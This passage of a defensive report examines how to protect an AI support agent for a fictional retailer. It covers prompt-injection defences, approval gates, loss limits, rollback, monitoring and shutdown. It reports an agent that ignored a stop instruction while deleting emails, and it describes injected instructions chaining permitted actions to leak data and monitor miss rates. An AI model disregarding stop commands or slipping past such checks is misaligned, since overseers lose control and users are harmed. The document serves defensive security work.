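The policy checks stopped every attack even in the ordinary agent, but they cut the average share of tasks it completed across the four settings from 84% to 42%. FIDES raised that to 50% by keeping untrusted text out of the context when the planning model didn't need it. Costa and colleagues present this as a gain of 8 percentage points over an ordinary agent with the same checks, but a business that currently has no protection would see a loss of 34 points.

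The setup in the hidden-variables row is the closest one tested to the dual-model pattern, but it has no quarantined model, so the agent couldn't use outside text to decide anything. This made the agent completely resistant to these attacks but lowered its score by about 38 points.

A better model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks under the policies, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Across all four settings it did 16 points better than an ordinary agent with the same checks. The improvement is encouraging, but both models are now old, so the size of the loss needs to be measured again.

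Some of the loss is intended, because many banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent. The right next step depended on the content of retrieved data in about 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, but in no more than 10% of the others. Customer support has many such tasks. For example, an email about a broken table leg may call for a refund, a spare part or a collection.

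The zeros come from a single type of attack, but that matters less than it would for a filter, because the policies don't depend on how an attacker words an instruction. The labelling is a more serious limitation, because the researchers knew in advance which fields AgentDojo's attacks use and marked them all as untrusted. A retailer has to work out for itself where attacks could arrive, and might wrongly mark its staff notes as trusted because only the staff and the agent write them. The tests also didn't cover the restricted yes-or-no answers.

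An agent can satisfy the policies and still make a poor decision. In one task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw a large payment, judged it suspicious and changed the password without opening the variable that explained what the payment was for. No attacker had influenced the decision, so FIDES correctly allowed it.

### PRUDENTIA: planning around the policies

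In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues presented PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES. Its planning model knows the labels and policies from the start, so it can avoid opening a variable when doing so would block a later step. On the AgentDojo benchmark, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer human approvals overall. On a second benchmark, WASP, it needed no human approvals, but none of the tasks required the agent to change its plan in response to what it read.

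The researchers also object to the usual way of measuring the loss. Tests count a task as failed if a protected agent would have to ask a person about a single step, and compare the result with an unprotected agent that never asks. In practice, businesses often make unprotected agents ask before every consequential action. Compared with those agents, even basic information-flow control reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks.

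PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. For an email containing ten small jobs, an employee answers one question instead of ten. But if she misses a hidden instruction in the email, the agent will treat that instruction as trusted too. The tests can't show how often this would happen, because they involved no attacks and assumed that the person always approved.

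### When the customer is also an outsider

Like Progent, CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA all trust the user's request, but the user in the retailer's chat is a customer.

Neither integrity label works for a customer's messages. If the retailer labels them trusted, she can ask for a neighbour's refund and the integrity policy won't block it. If it labels them untrusted, the policy blocks her own refund as well, because her request prompted it.

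Costa and colleagues describe a finer label that could help, a set of everyone who may have written a piece of data. Combining two pieces joins their sets of writers. The retailer could allow a change to an account only when

writers(request) ⊆ {account owner, retailer}

Helen Marsh could then change her own delivery address. If a driver's note had influenced the request, the set would also include the driver, and the order system would refuse the request. An attachment should count as the work of an unknown writer even if Helen uploaded it, because she may not have written it. The label still depends on the login system to identify her, and it can't show whether her claim is true.

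Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to a customer-service chatbot whose invented owner also happens to be a furniture retailer. They describe six patterns:

| Pattern | Restriction | What outside text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never reads their results | Which action it picks, if the text is in the request |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads outside text | The contents of those calls |
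| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer for that document |
| Dual model | The model that reads outside text has no tools | The values passed to tools |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | The values, unless a policy checks them |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message once it has served its purpose | The query made from the message |

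For customer service, they choose the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns. The dual-model pattern would help less, because the customer's message goes straight to the privileged model.

The action selector compares each message with a list of approved requests and runs one if it is close enough in meaning. An attacker may be able to manipulate the comparison, but every request on the list should be safe to run. However, the chatbot rejects any reasonable request that nobody thought to list.

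Context minimisation removes untrusted text from the model's context before the next step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks for a quote on a car and tries to talk the chatbot into a large discount. The system turns her message into a database query, then deletes the message, so the model doesn't see her argument for a discount when it writes the quote. Deleting the message also protects customers who are tricked into pasting a harmful prompt, because the prompt can't later get the model to put their details in the address of a link or image.

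Their chatbot is safer than the invented retailer's agent because it looks up answers in the company's own material, not in courier notes or attachments, and can do only what customers could do for themselves on the website, which doesn't include paying a refund. Ji and colleagues include direct injection by a malicious user among the five kinds of attack that SEAgent, described earlier, should stop.

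### Splitting the retailer's agent in two

The retailer can use several of these ideas without building a research system. It could split its agent into a front agent that reads what customers write and a back agent that makes changes.

The front agent reads chat messages, emails and attachments. It can look up orders and reply in the chat, but it can't change anything. The back agent can read orders, customer records and staff notes, send emails and courier requests, pay refunds and edit records and notes. It also reads the courier's responses, but it never sees the customer's words. Instead, it receives a form that the front agent fills in:

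| Field | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| Request | Track, return, refund or change address |
| Order | An order belonging to the logged-in customer |
| Reason | Not delivered, late, damaged or no longer wanted |

Conventional software checks the form and rejects anything else. The refund amount isn't on the form, because the back agent gets it from the order system. With the earlier formula, the 48 routes fall to 12:

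| Design | Inputs | Stores | Outlets | Changes | Disclosure routes | Alteration routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Front agent | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Back agent | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Front and back agents together | – | – | – | – | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The whole reduction depends on the form being unable to carry instructions. If someone adds a free-text box for further details, text from the chat, emails and attachments can reach the back agent. The back agent then has four untrusted inputs and 36 routes, and the total rises to 39. If it can also send free text to the front agent for use in the chat, all 48 routes return, so the back agent should report results as fixed codes, such as "refund paid".

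Some necessary fields are hard to restrict. A new delivery address has to contain words, for example, so a customer could type an instruction in the line for the building's name. The retailer could have the customer pick the address from a postal database and pass on only its reference number. Otherwise, the software could save the typed address without showing it to the back agent's model. The back agent might still read it in the customer record later, so the database has to keep the untrusted label with the address.

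Staff notes need the same care, and using fixed entries keeps untrusted text out of them. If the back agent instead copied a driver's remark into a note, the notes would again become an untrusted input. That would double the back agent's routes to 18 and bring the total to 21.

The count also leaves out the risk that an instruction in an attachment might get the front agent to submit a valid form for a return the customer never requested. Asking the customer to confirm the return would catch this, but it wouldn't catch a false claim by the customer herself. For a customer with two orders, the form has 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 possible versions, or five bits of information. The retailer can test what the back agent does with all 32, which it could never do with every possible email.

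The back agent handles so few possible forms that it hardly needs a language model. It uses one mainly to interpret the courier's free-text notes. If the retailer used the courier's standard status codes instead, conventional software could process the forms, and only the front agent's three routes would remain.

Customers would notice some of the restrictions. The front agent couldn't see a staff note promising free delivery, so it might quote the full delivery charge. No field would let a customer ask for her table to be left with a neighbour, but only after Thursday. The retailer would have to send these cases to an employee or add more fields, and each new field would need the same scrutiny as the first three.

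### Comparison with filters and model training

Filters and model training are easier to add than any of these designs. A filter checks text for injected instructions before the agent reads it, or checks replies for suspicious content before they go out. Training teaches the model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. Both reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, as the low injection success rates of the newest models show. Separating untrusted text from consequential actions limits what a successful attack can do, so the design doesn't have to be improved each time attackers find better methods.

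According to Willison, attackers who could keep revising their attempts defeated most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time. One reason, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang explain, is that an attacker can change a message's formatting, characters or language without changing its meaning, so a filter that looks for particular wording will miss it.

Training has a different weakness when several people share an agent. Ji and colleagues tested SecAlign, a training-based defence, in a simulated smart home. They combined the owner's request to read messages from guests with an attacker's instruction to open the front door, and found that the attack remained highly feasible. The model can't reliably identify who wrote each part from the wording alone, but could if the text were labelled by writer.

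Separating the models isn't enough if the planning model still reads untrusted text. IsolateGPT gives each tool its own language model and uses a central model to plan the work. Ji and colleagues got past this isolation by planting text in a database that IsolateGPT retrieved information from. In their tests, IsolateGPT also completed up to 34% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent.

A retailer that rents its model usually can't retrain it, but separation is still practical if the retailer can change how its agent is built. If it also rents the agent, it depends on its supplier to change both. Separation makes replies slower and more expensive because it adds calls to a quarantined model, and someone has to keep the labels accurate as the retailer adds new data.

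Separation does little to control the front agent's replies, so filters are still useful there. A customer might get the agent to insult the retailer and then post a screenshot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a filter that refuses questions unrelated to furniture, but point out that a customer can ask about sofas and make an unrelated request in the same message. The filter makes one decision for the whole message, so it may let both through.

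## Approvals, limits, shutdown and recovery

Even with narrow permissions and restricted forms, the furniture retailer's agent can still pay a refund that nobody is owed. Once it starts paying such refunds, the loss depends on how much it can pay out before a person or another system intervenes, and how much of that the retailer can reverse.

### Which actions should wait for approval

An approval gate holds an action until a person or an independent system decides whether it can proceed. OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. Those actions make up almost everything a support agent does, so the retailer has to be more selective about which ones need a check.

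*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do. Software first applies rules that forbid an action, then rules that allow one, and sends the remaining actions to a person. The retailer could forbid refunds to any card except the one used to pay for the order, allow refunds of up to £50 on orders the courier lists as lost, and have an employee decide on the rest.

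An employee who is asked to approve an action needs to see its effect, the record it concerns and its destination. A prompt to approve "use of the payment tool" omits all three, whereas she could judge "pay £85 to the original card for order 48213, which the courier lists as delivered without a signature".

A request can look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction gets the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the file contains data the agent isn't allowed to send.

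The researchers had 80 volunteers review such requests with one of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
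| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the consequence may have reduced bad approvals further, but the adjusted 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each of the last two interfaces.

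Even with the best interface, reviewers could refuse more legitimate requests than bad ones where bad requests are rare. If 5 of the retailer's 500 daily refund requests were bad, reviewers who performed as in the last row would approve about one bad request and refuse about 70 legitimate ones. Real reviewers would probably refuse fewer legitimate requests, since they wouldn't expect half of all requests to be bad, but they might also approve more bad ones.

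### The reviewers' workload

Suppose the retailer handles 10,000 conversations a day and 5% of them involve a refund. An employee who approves every refund would have to make 500 decisions a day. At two minutes each, these would take about 17 hours, or more than two full shifts.

People can decide much faster than that. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people outside the software industry approved or refused all 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. They took about 142 seconds each, or 8 seconds per action. At that speed, reviewing 500 refunds would take just over an hour, but the reviewer wouldn't have time to open the courier's record.

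Those participants blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. The figure partly depends on which actions Yan counted as going beyond it. One was phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed and many people would consider helpful. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when they find a request worth reading.

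To measure carelessness directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An employee who spends two minutes on each refund would reach 50 in under two hours.

Anthropic ran the study to justify replacing the prompts with a classifier, a model that decides which actions to block. The testers also weren't risking their own work, and a refund is easier to understand than a command. Still, the test supports limiting how many decisions one reviewer makes in a row. The retailer could also add made-up bad requests to the queue, without letting them run, and measure how many its own reviewers catch.

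Too many approval prompts can also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files. In 80 of them, automatic approval contributed to the problem, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files.

Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan had another 35 participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. A retailer gets more from rules that allow or forbid an action outright, such as never paying a refund to a different card.

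### Does approval defeat the purpose of automation?

A retailer that buys an agent to save labour has little reason to want 17 hours of approvals a day. It can reduce that work by requiring approval only for the refunds that matter most. If most refunds are for delivery charges and only a fifth exceed £50, reviewing those above £50 takes 100 decisions a day, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, reports that about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode lead to an interruption.

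The saving depends on the rule for choosing which actions need approval. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a rule that requires approval whenever an action can't be restored exactly. They applied it to recorded runs from AgentDojo and τ²-bench without rerunning the agents. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have required 1,904 approvals, or about 1.6 per run. At the same rate, the retailer would face nearly 16,000 approvals a day. Most customer emails can't be undone but are harmless, so reversibility is a poor test without some measure of the possible damage.

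### Calculating the maximum loss

Refunds of £50 or less now go out without anyone reading them. The retailer can still limit the total:

maximum loss = value cap × permitted rate × time to detection

If refunds are capped at £50 each and 200 an hour, and the retailer takes three hours to detect a problem, the maximum loss is £50 × 200 × 3 = £30,000. These figures are illustrative too, but a business can use the formula to compare remedies. The retailer averages 500 refunds a day, or about 21 an hour, so it could probably lower the hourly limit to 60 and still cope with busy periods. The maximum loss would then fall to £9,000.

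The calculation holds only if the payment system enforces the cap and the rate. The cap has to cover all refunds on an order, or the agent could pay £85 as two refunds of £42.50. The rate has to cover all conversations together, or an attacker could open a hundred chats and use the full allowance in each.

Time to detection is the hardest number to guarantee. If the fault begins at 11 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 8 a.m. on Monday, 57 hours at the original limits cost up to £570,000. A daily budget limits the loss even if nobody notices the fault. A budget of £20,000 a day for automatic refunds would cover 400 refunds at the cap, and the loss over the same period couldn't exceed £70,000. But an attacker who uses up the budget leaves honest customers waiting for an employee.

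### Why the formula doesn't work for data

A cap on transaction value does not limit disclosures. The retailer can limit record lookups to 200 an hour, and if each lookup returns one customer's record, the lookups can expose at most 600 customers in three hours. If one lookup can return 10,000 records, limiting lookups gives almost no protection, so the retailer also has to limit the number of records returned.

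Even a reliable count of records doesn't limit the harm. One of the 600 might belong to a woman who moved house to escape a violent partner, and exposing her address could do more damage than exposing all the others together. The harm also continues after detection, because whoever received the data still has it, whereas refunds stop costing money once the payments stop. The retailer therefore has to rely on keeping the records out of the agent's reach or blocking the route by which they could leave.

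### Delaying and reversing changes

A staged write gives the retailer time to stop a change that the agent has requested. The change goes into a pending area, where software or an employee can check it, and takes effect only when one of them confirms it or a waiting period ends. Until then, the agent and other systems have to treat it as unconfirmed. If the agent tells a customer that her refund is complete while the payment is still pending, the retailer may have to cancel a refund it has promised.

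After a change has taken effect, the retailer may need a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the old one. *POLAR* (2026) traces the use of such transactions in agents to the "saga" pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga divides a long piece of work into small transactions, each with an operation that can reverse its effects. For a mistaken refund, the retailer might work backwards from the last step by withdrawing the claim against the courier, then deleting the staff note, then reclaiming the payment.

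| Effect | How to delay it | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Hold the payment for an hour | Ask for the money back | A customer who refuses or has spent it |
| New delivery address | Keep it pending until dispatch | Restore the old address | A parcel already on its way |
| Staff note | Hide it until an employee accepts it | Delete it | Decisions that relied on it |
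| Courier request | Send requests hourly | Cancel it | A wasted journey and any data disclosed |
| Email | Hold it for ten minutes | Send a correction | Whatever the recipient has read |

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. The business must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent or person making the repair must already have the right to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first condition, so it can't undo the disclosure of a phone number to a stranger.

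Restoring a backup can also destroy good work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, replacing a whole file with an earlier copy erased edits someone else had made after the agent's change. A method that compared the versions preserved edits to separate paragraphs and held overlapping ones for a decision. If the retailer's agent wrongly changes a customer's address on Monday and she updates her phone number on Tuesday, restoring the whole record from before the agent's change would erase the new number. The repair should change only the address.

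The two researchers placed 115 of 536 tools from MCP servers in their least reversible class, but these labels are drafts. When one of them reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft labels and 67 were stricter. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an outsider seeing a change. A retailer would need to decide this for each of its own tools, for example by checking whether correcting an address automatically emails the customer.

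A language model can help find a suitable repair, but it can also choose the wrong payment to reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises SagaLLM for this risk, since SagaLLM uses a model to work out the inputs for compensating calls. It is safer to save the payment reference when the refund goes through and have conventional software use it. Some repairs also need coordination. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), reversing one agent's work may affect changes another agent made in the meantime.

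Recovery can cause mistakes. If the payment system pays £85 but its reply gets lost, the harness may try again, bringing the total paid to £170. If both attempts carry the same request number, the payment system can recognise the second as a repeat. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes earlier systems that use stable request identities and saved completion records for this purpose. Few agent projects can even reverse changes. Of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026), 27 offered any rollback mechanism.

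### Detecting failures as they happen

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published by the non-profit Partnership on AI in September 2025, defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or alerts a person. The report's contributors, who came from industry, universities and civil society, recommend more monitoring when the stakes are high, actions are hard to reverse, or the agent has more freedom, such as being able to combine tools or remember earlier sessions. They also recommend checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because each catches different failures.

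The retailer could monitor refunds with a simple counter that stops automatic payments when they exceed 60 in an hour. This would detect sudden misuse of a flaw within the hour, but a thief who adds five £50 refunds an hour would stay below the threshold and collect £180,000 in 30 days. Catching the thief requires a different check, such as comparing each day's refunds for missing parcels with the courier's delivery records.

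Monitors that judge the meaning of an action have produced encouraging but limited results. Hossain and colleagues built one that records which data went into each file, then checks whether the next action would break the user's instructions. If the record is incomplete, it reports "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer who relied on it would get no warning about the other 13. When used to block actions, it reduced the rate of harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

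Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw. People caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943. In a separate test by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI safety, changes to the classifier reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7% on attacks designed to defeat it. In another test, no prompt injections succeeded in 720 attempts on each of three Claude models with the classifier on. But the average success rate without it was only 0.09%, so this is weak evidence of the classifier's effect. *Measuring the Permission Gate* found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks than Anthropic had reported for an earlier version.

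All these monitors worked on office or coding tasks. It is not obvious how a classifier that recognises a command to delete a database would detect a customer's lie about her table.

Monitoring requires money and human attention. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that one set of Anthropic classifiers originally added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more expensive one only on suspicious cases. People still have to investigate the alerts, and security teams already miss important ones among thousands of false alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore want businesses to concentrate monitoring on high-risk work.

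An internal agent at Meta reportedly exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. Two hours of faulty refunds would cost the retailer at most £20,000 under the original limits, but the formula gives no comparable figure for the data exposed at Meta.

### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

Agents do not reliably stop when told to. Yan describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and continued after she told it to stop. The stop control therefore has to be outside the model, in the harness or in the systems the agent calls.

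Stopping the agent and revoking its access are separate operations. A token can outlast its task, and OpenAI points out that revoking a token doesn't stop work already under way. Suppose the retailer shuts down the harness after finding a series of false refunds. The payment system may still have 40 accepted refunds waiting to go out, and the courier's connector may still hold a working token. If the retailer revokes the tokens instead, the harness can't request new refunds, but those 40 may still go out.

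The retailer therefore has to do four things:

1. Stop the harness from starting or continuing the affected tasks.
2. Revoke the tokens, including refresh tokens, as Salesloft and Salesforce did after the Drift breach.
3. Cancel actions that are waiting in other systems.
4. Attempt a harmless call with the old token to confirm that each system rejects it.

Some systems accept a token until it expires, even after the issuer has revoked it. Under the original refund limits, this delay could cost about £830 if tokens last five minutes and £240,000 if they last a day. Time to detection in the loss formula should therefore include the delay before a shutdown takes effect.

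A complete shutdown would leave 10,000 customers a day without an agent. OpenAI advises removing only as much of an agent's authority as is needed to contain the problem. If the retailer knows that the fault affects only refunds, it could disable them and let the agent continue tracking parcels. If the agent may be disclosing records, tracking has to stop too. Meta took a similar risk of disabling too little when it left other ways into its account recovery system open.

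The retailer should decide in advance who can order a shutdown and what evidence they need before restarting. OpenAI recommends practising with a simulated compromised tool and an attempted data transfer before giving an agent broad autonomy. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends written procedures that staff can follow without the agent's infrastructure, which matters if employees normally find orders by asking the agent.

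### Connecting the customer to the effect

To repair the damage, investigators need to know which customer asked for what, which agent acted, and what changed. Ordinary logging often scatters these facts across separate systems. The order system might record only that the shared service account read order 48213, while the payment system records that the same account issued an £85 refund. Neither entry identifies the conversation that led to the refund.

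OpenAI's minimum list of log entries, applied to this refund, could look like this:

| What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Customer | Customer 7731, logged in |
| Agent and task | Support agent 4, task 9054, missing delivery |
| Context and policy | Courier status "delivered", no signature, refund policy version 8 |
| Action and destination | Refund £85 for order 48213 to the original card |
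| Decision | Over £50, approved by employee 16 |
| Effect | £85 paid, payment reference 3310 |

The task number has to appear in every system's log entry. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that investigators can't reliably tell from ordinary audit logs whose authority an agent used, and proposes a permanent identifier for each delegation. If the retailer's agent passes the job to a second agent, the second agent should carry the same identifier. Partnership on AI has found that current agent software doesn't consistently produce the records businesses need, so the retailer may have to add these fields itself.

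The log should include blocked attempts as well as completed actions, since a series of refused refunds may be the first sign of an attack. The log also needs protection from the agent and from anyone who takes control of the agent. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes signed entries that each include a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of fingerprints. Checking actions and producing these records added less than ten milliseconds per action.

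Recording every word would create another store of personal data that a thief could steal. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that an exhaustive record can collect more about customers and workers than a dispute requires, and still give an injured person no way to get a remedy. For most refunds, the retailer can log the courier's status code and a reference to the conversation, and store the conversation itself for a shorter time with tighter access.

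The log should also link each outside effect to the stored records that justified it, as *Always-On Agents* recommends. If an employee discovers the false staff note about late deliveries, she can search for every refund that relied on it. Without that link, deleting the note would prevent new mistakes, but she would have to check every delivery refund since the agent wrote the note.
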